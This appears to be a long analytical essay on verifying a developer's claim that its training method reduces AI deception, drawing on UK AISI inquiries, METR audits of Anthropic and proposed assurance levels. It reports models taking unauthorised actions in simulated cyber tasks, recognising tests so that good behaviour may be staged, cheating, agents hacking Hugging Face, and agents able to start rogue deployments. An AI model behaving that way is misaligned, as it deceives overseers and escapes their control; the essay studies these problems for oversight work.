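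An inquiry into the causes, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), followed on 23 October. The researchers recreated the situation in simulations with several models, focusing on Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. They worked closely with Anthropic under agreed terms for sharing transcripts. They left GPT-6 Astra out of part of the analysis because it recognised the simulations too often for them to trust the results. They called their evidence about the causes fairly indirect because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5. Anthropic published its own analysis, which UK AISI (2026) acknowledged in its summary.

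### When institutes test together

B might not accept a verdict from a single institute, particularly one that was based in another country or had worked closely with A. If several institutes tested the same model separately and reached the same verdict, it would be harder to dismiss.

Institutes have worked together since 2024, when the British and American bodies agreed to test advanced models jointly. They evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 in December. In July 2026, they reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed leading American models in cyber capability. In July 2025, the wider international network held an exercise on AI agents that covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. UK AISI describes its purpose as advancing testing methods.

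Joint work of this kind pools expertise, but it does not show whether two institutes working separately would get the same answer about deception. To find out, they would have to test the same model without seeing each other's results, and then compare them.

Even good institutes would sometimes report different results for the same model, partly by chance. If the true cheating rate of GPT-5.6 Sol is 12.6%, two institutes that each ran it 475 times could easily report 11% and 14%. Differences in set-up would also affect results. UK AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability, so an institute with a larger computing budget could honestly report higher capability for the same model.

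The realism of the simulation can also affect the results of misbehaviour tests. Souly and colleagues ran the same sabotage scenarios in the original version of Petri and in their improved version, and the models suspected a test significantly less often in the improved one. Two institutes using different versions might therefore disagree about a model because it recognised one test and not the other.

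The network's first guidance document, from July 2026, addresses some of these difficulties and is meant to make evaluations easier to compare. According to the AI Security Institute, it covers the settings used to generate a model's outputs, the criteria for scoring them, and ways to draw out a model's full ability. The next priority is agents, where most of the difficulties described above arise.

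Secrecy is likely to remain a problem. The Canadian institute has argued that evaluators should share as much as they can about their methods but withhold details that could help attackers or end up in training data. A test for A's method would have to stay hidden from A, so other institutes could repeat it only if they received it in confidence. The institutes could share hidden tests within the network, but B couldn't inspect the tests itself and would have to trust the network as a whole.

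### From "this model passed" to "this technique works"

Suppose several institutes test A's newest model and all find that it rarely misreports its work. B still has no reason to retrain its own model unless A's method caused the good result. A very similar problem arose in the inquiry into Mythos 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cyber challenges, with at least two runs of each, and recorded how often a model attempted the most serious type of unauthorised action. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5, another newer Anthropic model, in none. A company that had introduced a new training method between two such models could present these figures as a major success.

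The newer models misbehaved less than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that "we cannot confidently attribute the decrease" to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the change. The two organisations had shared their findings and agreed that Mythos 5 behaved worst.

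Opus 5.5 did not misbehave in any of 300 runs, which puts its true rate of misbehaviour in that simulation below about 1%. More runs would not have helped much, because the remaining uncertainty is about whether the simulation predicts real behaviour and which of the many differences between the models produced the result.

Testing matched models would separate the method's effect from the effects of those other differences. A could make two copies of a partly trained model and finish training both with the same data and computing power, using the new method on only one. The other copy should receive an equal amount of extra training on something irrelevant, in case extra training of any kind improves the results. B and at least one other developer would do the same with their own models. All the developers would hand over their copies under neutral labels, so that the testers didn't know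 which ones had received the method.

The assessor should write new tests and keep them secret until every copy is final, because developers who had seen the tests could train for them, even by accident. It should also run the tests on a few models with planted deception, to check that the tests can detect it. It should record how often each copy identifies a situation as a possible test. If the treated copies misreport less but do this more often, the assessor will face the same problem as the Mythos 5 inquiry, but it will know that the method caused both changes.

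The number of matched pairs would matter more than the number of runs. With 500 runs per copy, chance in the testing would almost never produce a gap as wide as 8% against 1%. But accidents in training can also make two copies turn out differently. Suppose a useless method is equally likely to make a copy look better or worse, and the assessor approves a method only if every pair favours it. The assessor would then approve a useless method one time in eight with three pairs (½ × ½ × ½), and one time in 32 with five.

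Five pairs of full-size models would be extremely expensive, probably more so than the retraining B is trying to avoid. The assessor could save money by using only three pairs and requiring a large improvement in each, which chance would rarely produce. It could also use smaller models, but B would then doubt that the result applied to its large one. As a compromise, the assessor could run most pairs on small models and, if those results were encouraging, run one full-size pair at each company.

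None of the UK AISI studies described above was a comparison of this kind. The case study, the cheating tests and the inquiry all examined models that developers had trained for their own purposes, so the institute could not control what differed between them. It also has no legal power to demand that A and B train matching copies.

UK AISI has judged a technique in another field, however. In October 2026 it assessed whether filtering training data works as a safeguard for open-weight protein models, which anyone can download and modify. It found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone later trained the model further. B wants a similar verdict on A's method. AISI's verdict was easier to reach because outsiders can experiment on open-weight models without the developer's help. The safeguard also concerns what a model can do, so there is less risk of being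 misled by a model that behaves well only under observation.

### How a safety case could help

Even without a matched comparison, A could set out its reasoning in a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries with dangerous equipment followed. UK AISI announced plans to sketch safety cases for advanced AI in August 2024. It has since published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities, and an example safety case that covers safeguards against misuse.

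The author of a safety case starts from a main claim, such as "this model can work as a research assistant without dangerously misleading its overseers", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. A's might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence A could offer | B's likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely misreports its work in tests | An institute's results on unseen tasks | The tasks were too few or too easy |
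| It behaves the same way in real use | Measurements of how often it suspects a test | It may suspect a test without mentioning it |
| The new method caused the improvement | A matched pair of A's models | One pair could differ by accident |
| Overseers would catch the remaining false reports | Trials of the monitoring system with planted faults | Real deception may look different |

This would be better than two numbers in an announcement because it shows which assumptions connect the test results to the main claim. B would have to say which line it rejected, and an assessor could then examine that line. The case would still be about A's model in a particular use. Only the third claim concerns the method, and B could not copy that claim into a safety case for its own model without new evidence.

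Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without most of the practice. Their critique focuses on timing. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case during design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model, on the grounds that the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that tests are only one part of the case for flying them.

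They also find gaps in the reasoning. One published framework gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but doesn't explain why that evidence establishes the claim. A company would make the same mistake if it supported the claim that its model "does not deceive its overseers" only with the result "under 1% in testing". Without proper risk management, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company already planned to do.

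Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected to safety cases more broadly. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. They answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development, so his objection applies mainly to the AI version of safety cases.

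Defenders of the AI version could reply to Feakins and colleagues that aircraft engineers usually know why a design choice makes an engine safer, while AI developers often can't say which training choices made a model honest. A record of careful decisions would therefore be weaker evidence for AI, and developers have to rely more on testing the result. The critique acknowledges that some AI researchers have discussed the earlier stages of development, although in little detail.

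On balance the critics are probably right about what B needs. A safety case that A had maintained since the start of training would list the changes between the old model and the new one, and the tests A ran along the way. Järviniemi and colleagues lacked that kind of information when they tried to explain the improvement after Mythos 5. Even if A didn't fully understand why its method worked, the record would help an assessor rule out other explanations.

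A safety case would not easily lead to a certificate. Some AI researchers have suggested turning good safety cases into fixed standards. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases belong to a style of regulation that sets goals and lets each company argue how it meets them in its own circumstances. A certifier would want to apply the same test to every company, which is difficult when their arguments can differ.

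### Certificates and mandates

UK AISI does not certify AI systems. Its early doubts about doing so seem to persist, since it still described alignment tests as nascent in November 2025. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, tasked it with informing policymakers and supplying technical tools for governance and regulation, leaving regulation itself to others.

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026), AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to work with them on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. The paper followed the Prime Minister's commitment in September to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems.

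B could therefore read a favourable report on A's model and change nothing. B would find A's method harder to ignore if it became part of an agreed standard, but the people writing that standard would want to know whether the method works on models other than A's. They could find out only if B and other developers agreed to train the matching copies and let outsiders examine them.

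## Access to models and internal evidence

Comparing matched models would need copies from both A and B, and auditing A's figures would need A's private records. Outside assessors rarely get either. Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field as of December 2025 and found that most assessors used AI models on the same terms as the public, and only a few had early or privileged access.

### Six kinds of access

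The table lists the main kinds of access, roughly from shallowest to deepest, each with a false claim it could expose if A had made it.

| Kind of access | What the assessor can do | A false claim it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Use the model as any customer would | The model rarely misreports its work, when it often does so in ordinary use |
| Early model | Test several versions before release, some without their usual safeguards | The new method caused the improvement, when the version before it did just as well |
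| Reasoning traces | Read what the model writes to itself before answering | The model never suspected a test |
| Weights and internals | Examine and alter the numbers that training has set, and watch the model's internal computations | The tendency to deceive is gone, when slight retraining brings it back |
| Training records | Check the training data, test logs and use of computing power | A announced all its results and never trained on the test questions |
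| Staff interviews | Ask the people involved how they made their decisions | The safety team finished its planned checks and approved the release freely |

The order is only rough, because a company could let an assessor interview its staff and still refuse to share the weights. Engineers call access "black-box" if the assessor can only send inputs and read outputs, "white-box" if the assessor can also inspect the model's internals, and "grey-box" for anything in between.

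The records matter most for one of B's first doubts, which was whether A ran one set of tests or twenty. Suppose A's new models misreport their work 3% of the time, and each set contains 100 tasks. A single set has about a 5% chance of showing no false reports. If A runs twenty sets, the chance that at least one shows none is about 62%, and A could truthfully announce that result. An assessor with only the finished model could estimate the true rate by running many more tasks, but would need the test logs to learn that A had picked its best set.

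An assessor also has to know that it has the right model. A company might hand over a version that behaves better than the one it sells, perhaps only because its engineers changed the product afterwards. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing a statistical signature of the tested model with that of the released one. They also warn of "portfolio blindness", where an auditor clears a company's best-known model and misses a riskier one that the company uses only internally.

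### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level describes how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions, whether or not they favour the company.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Estimated readiness, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, its reasoning traces and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Already feasible |
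| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, past incidents, staff from several teams | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years | White-box access to all models, the training data, and any process or decision the auditor asks about | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
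| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

The proposal rates the best practice of the time as AAL-1 and counts METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at that level. Three of its contributors worked at METR, so this classification may be generous to METR, although AAL-1 is the lowest grade on the scale.

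The difference between the first two levels matters for A's claim. An AAL-1 auditor reads the company's documents and runs its own tests. An AAL-2 auditor also repeats a sample of the company's internal tests to check whether the company ran them as described, and can catch a company that announced only its favourable results. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit costs $300,000–$600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. Even the top figure is probably small compared with the cost of training several pairs of full-size models.

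The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not yet feasible, partly for technical reasons. To rule out a secret training run, auditors have to account for nearly all of a company's computing power, which is hard to do well. AAL-3 would require records with cryptographic proof of their origin, so that nobody could edit them undetected. For AAL-4, the hardware would have to certify what it had run, and auditors would destroy samples of it to look for tampering.

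AAL-3 calls for institutional arrangements that are also missing: a lead auditor who stays for years, funding from outside the audited company, and an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. The estimated dates assumed heavy investment would begin soon.

### How much access would satisfy B?

If B suspects A of carelessness or selective reporting, AAL-2 would probably be enough. The auditor could look for the other nineteen sets of tests, repeat some of them and ask the staff who ran them why A announced only one.

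AAL-2 would be much weaker against fraud. If A hid one damning set of results among 40 and the auditor sampled ten, the auditor would have a one-in-four chance of finding it, and no chance if A had deleted the record. AAL-3 should catch most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party would still not rely on it when the stakes are very high. They designed AAL-4 for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China.

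B has less at stake, and it can test the method on its own model. It has full access to that model, so it doesn't need to trust A to know what its own treated and untreated copies did. A reasonable minimum for B would be an AAL-2 audit of A's results, together with matched copies from both companies. Waiting for AAL-3 would take until at least 2027, and by then A would probably have changed the method.

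Brundage and colleagues list "unknown weaknesses in state-of-the-art alignment techniques" among the uncertainties that remain even at AAL-3, and B fears that A's method has such a weakness.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's work with Anthropic is the best-documented example of an outside assessor examining a developer's private evidence. Anthropic writes reports on the risks of its own models, and METR reviews them. The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material, so METR could see what the public version left out. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not have been robust against a developer trying to game the review.

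The next report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to enable a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions in pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. In its March 2026 review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Its main doubt was about Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It considered several supporting claims weak without further experiments.

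Anthropic again shared the unredacted report. METR (2026) assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. This assessment lets outsiders, who can't read the missing passages, learn whether an independent reader thought it reasonable to remove them.

In another review, in May 2026, METR examined Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". For example, the report used a survey of how staff used the model, but METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but it had other evidence, including its own tests and the absence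 of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

METR's May review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), was less thorough about what Anthropic had withheld. It notes that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen in other projects, but METR did not examine whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

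In both reviews, METR drew some of its confidence from what had happened since the model's release. It would have been less sure about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The lack of incidents is sensible evidence about catastrophes, which people would notice, but it would be poor evidence for A's claim because successful deception goes unnoticed. An assessor of A's method would have to rely much more on A's internal tests, and METR's strongest doubts about Anthropic were about its internal tests.

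The reviews also show how easily a company could misuse agreement by advertising that METR agreed the risk was very low and leaving out that METR found the company's argument inadequate. B should therefore check in any verdict on A whether the assessor believes the claim and whether A's evidence is the reason.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and the reviewers described it as relatively lightweight. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions. Because of the veto, readers cannot know whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsher review.

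### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. All four companies took part.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models and to their raw reasoning traces. The companies also supplied private information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

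METR organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust against efforts to shut them down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

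The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft one week before the planned publication date, and METR made small edits in response to their comments. This was progress over earlier arrangements, under which METR had to submit some reports for approval.

METR was frank about the other terms, which were less strict:

- A company could leave the project silently before approving the use of its non-public information.
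- Companies could redact or anonymise their private information, and METR noted this explicitly only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.
- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capability or safety.

If companies can withdraw silently, a report could mislead readers even if every sentence in it were true. If four of eight companies had poor safety practices and two of those four withdrew, a report on the remaining six would show poor practices in a third of them, when the share among the original eight was half, and readers couldn't tell from the report that any company had left. If A and B ever submit to an arbiter, they should agree beforehand that it will announce any withdrawal.

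The reluctance to compare companies would be an even bigger obstacle. METR explains that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this dependence influenced the project's design and smaller decisions. The compromise seems reasonable for a survey of risks across the industry, since four companies probably wouldn't have taken part in a public ranking. But an arbiter between A and B has to say whose claim is right, which would very likely displease one of them.

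### Assessors on the premises

By the second half of 2026, METR was also working inside developers' offices. In August it published an inquiry at OpenAI, whose AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working on OpenAI's premises over six days and report that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

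However, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Many of the key events happened that week, but the full account of what came before and after was in OpenAI's own report. A could similarly invite an assessor to check only the test that produced its best figures. B should ask who chose the assessor's question, as well as who read the answer before publication.

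The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR says a thorough inquiry into such behaviour would need. Investigators would have to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incidents, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see how this changed the behaviour. This last step resembles the matched comparison that A and B need, and the developer would have to train a model specially for the investigators.

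METR then carried out its longest published assessment at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team examined internal performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times.

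This review was closer to AAL-2 in length and range of evidence than METR's earlier reviews were, though it covered research speed rather than alignment. METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

Readers got much less evidence than METR did. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

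Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem for outsiders, who must trust the assessor's judgement as well as its honesty. If a hidden record plainly showed that a test took place, trusting the assessor's honesty would be enough, but a competitor's engineers might well interpret an ambiguous record differently. An AAL therefore describes the auditor's confidence, but B's confidence also depends on how much of the evidence B can see.

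Deep access can still reveal things that the public would miss. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement left out the uncertainty, though it wasn't exactly false. An assessor with A's private report could also find out if A's "less than 1%" rested on an uncertain estimate.

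METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR disagreed with Anthropic on a point of practical importance, because it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement appeared in the review even though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from it.

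Anthropic expanded this access in October 2026. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto publication. These terms are better than those Jurkovic and colleagues worked under, but the November assessment shows how much a company can remove without a veto.

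METR and Anthropic had also agreed in September on an inquiry into incidents involving Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The inquiry does not seem to have produced a public report yet. METR's online list of updates included none as of 23 November, and its home page featured none on 5 December. The list omits some of METR's other reports, so it may have omitted one on this inquiry too.

### Access can be withdrawn

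All this access depends on the companies' consent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke, so it cannot check Anthropic as a regulator can check a bank. Gyges therefore rejects a comparison made by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, between embedded assessors and the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges is right, although an assessor with no legal power can still learn a great deal and publish it while the access lasts.

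Governments can also interrupt access. UK AISI has no power to compel developers to share their models, and in September 2026 it briefly faced losing early access to the most important ones. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed a report by Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until after a US review. The White House reportedly wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners.

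The request lasted less than three weeks. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give UK AISI early access without conflict with their own government. The White House and the companies had not confirmed the reporting that both newspaper accounts relied on.

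A three-week gap can matter because early access is valuable only before a model's release. If A released its model during such a gap, UK AISI would have to test the public version afterwards, without the earlier versions and private information that A might have provided. B might also wonder whether an institute would soften a verdict to avoid losing future access.

A contract could reduce the danger by requiring A and B to give the assessor all the matched copies and records before testing began, so that neither could withdraw after seeing bad early results. Borrowing a rule from financial auditing, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an adverse inference if a company denies access without adequate justification. This would strongly deter A from refusing, but it would be unfair if A's government had ordered the refusal, so the contract would have to treat that case separately.

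### What the law requires

The European Union has the stronger legal power. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model either to determine whether a company complies with the Act, when the company's documents are not enough to tell, or to investigate large-scale risks. It can request access to the model, including the source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses access can be fined. METR already provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

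Article 92 would help B only indirectly. The Commission would assess whether A complied with the law or posed a serious risk, and it could do both without deciding whether A's training method works. B would have no right to start the evaluation or to see A's trade secrets afterwards. But A could not stop the evaluation by withdrawing consent, and a public finding that A had misdescribed its test results would be useful to B.

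American law relies more on disclosure. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and state how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require developers to give outside evaluators access. Brundage and colleagues judge that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act only partly cover unintended behaviour by AI systems, a category that includes deceiving overseers. They rate the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as covering this category fully.

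The US Commerce Department's testing institute relies on voluntary agreements. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic noted when it announced METR's access. Under such a pledge, A can choose the assessor and the terms. On 9 October, according to The Straits Times, President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. B might learn from such a report that A's model had misbehaved in public, but not whether A's method had anything to do with it.

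### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anthropic argues that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Theft is also a risk. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and they think other cases have probably gone unreported. Privacy and export laws can restrict what a company may show to outsiders. And if two developers share an auditor, each may worry that the auditor will pass its ideas to the other.

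Attackers also target assessors. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. An assessor that held A's and B's weights would attract more determined attackers.

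Brundage and colleagues describe several ways to protect secrets without giving up the audit:

- Auditors can work on the company's premises, or on monitored devices that the company supplies.
- A "clean room", a sealed physical or digital workspace, can let people analyse sensitive files without taking them away. Companies already use these when they negotiate mergers.
- An audit firm can divide the work so that each person sees only part of the evidence, or show the most sensitive files to a small group under a strict confidentiality agreement.
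- Secure hardware can let auditors run hidden tests on a hidden model, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. Anthropic and UK AISI have taken part in a trial of this, but only on small systems outside commercial use.

On-site work is the most practical of these for now, as METR's stays at OpenAI and Anthropic show. It protects A's files better than sending copies elsewhere. But if A also owns the computers, it might be able to watch the assessor's tests and learn how to pass them. The assessor should therefore write and run its hidden tests somewhere A cannot observe.

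None of these arrangements lets B judge the evidence for itself. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra was one of the investigators at OpenAI, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. She thinks outside scientists will generally have to trust that assessors aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust the assessors' judgement on hard scientific questions. Publication also lets others see which assessors are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. She admits that METR's inquiry at OpenAI was not fully transparent, since METR did not release its prompts or code.

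Cotra also objects to the whole idea of verifying safety claims at this stage. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague for anyone to prove or disprove, and that outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence. A's claim is more precise than most, because an auditor can check whether the 8% and 1% figures are correct. Her objection still applies to the broader claim that the method stops deception, because testing that claim requires new experiments more than an audit.

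She also points out that developers learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. A private programme for sharing evidence between companies could in theory serve the same purpose, but she reports that people have tried this and found it very difficult.

Anthropic says it made its redactions because the information could accelerate other developers. This reason is hard for an outsider to assess because the same deletion can both slow a race towards dangerous systems and protect a business, which are both legitimate aims. In A's case, a useful compromise would be to publish everything about the tests and keep only the training method confidential. B could then examine the number of runs, the scoring rules, the failures and the signs that models had recognised a test. The assessor would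 have to withhold the test questions until after the final run, when they could no longer help A pass.

The method itself is harder to protect, because someone has to apply it to B's model. Either A reveals the method to B's engineers, who work for a competitor, or A's engineers get access to B's model. B could appoint a "clean team", a few employees who may see A's method but take no part in B's commercial decisions. Those employees would still remember the method when they returned to their normal work, so B would have to keep them away from model training for a time. The assessor could instead train both companies' copies in a secure facility, if it had the computing power and staff who knew how to train a frontier model.

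## Who is qualified to judge when experts disagree

Most people who know how to train a frontier model work for the companies that build them. An assessor that wants to compare A's copies with B's has to hire from a small group that A and B are also trying to hire. More money would ease this shortage, but people with all the right skills would still disagree about how hard alignment is, and so about how far to trust a result like A's.

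### The shortage of skill outside the companies

The UK AI Security Institute pays well for a government body. A 2025 advertisement for one of its research posts, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness London, UK*, offered up to £145,000 a year. Basic salary made up £68,770 of that, and the rest was a special allowance for technical talent, an exception to normal civil service pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute still pays less than the private sector. The exact difference is hard to state because frontier developers pay senior researchers partly in shares, whose value can change sharply between funding rounds.

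The institute has managed to recruit despite lower pay, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has been effective at bringing top technical people into government. Several of its leaders have worked for AI developers. According to the AI Security Institute, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, moved the other way, leaving in 2025 and joining Anthropic. Such moves spread knowledge but could also lead to capture.

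The institute can't recruit as freely as a company. The advertised post needed security clearance, which normally requires at least two years of residence in the UK, so a specialist in San Francisco could not move to London and start work immediately. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn the institute against overstretching its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset.

An assessor of A's method wouldn't need all of A's skills, because each company's own engineers could train its matched copies. But B has reason to want the method to fail. If B's engineers applied it half-heartedly, B's treated copies would show little improvement. The assessor would need at least one or two people with enough experience of large training runs to notice the lack of effort, and someone who left a developer two years ago may no longer be able to.

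### How far apart the experts are

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' published estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which range from 0% (Yann LeCun), through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano), to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). LeCun and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, so a lack of technical skill can't explain the gap between their estimates.

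In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tested whether long discussion would bring the views of 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics closer together (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*). The concerned group were specialists recommended by staff at the study's funder and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and two were specialists. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, debating and forecasting the probability that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100.

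The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even this small change was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain it either, at least among the sceptics, who spent a median of 80 hours on the project (the concerned group spent 31). The groups even agreed on roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they put little trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned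 group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones.

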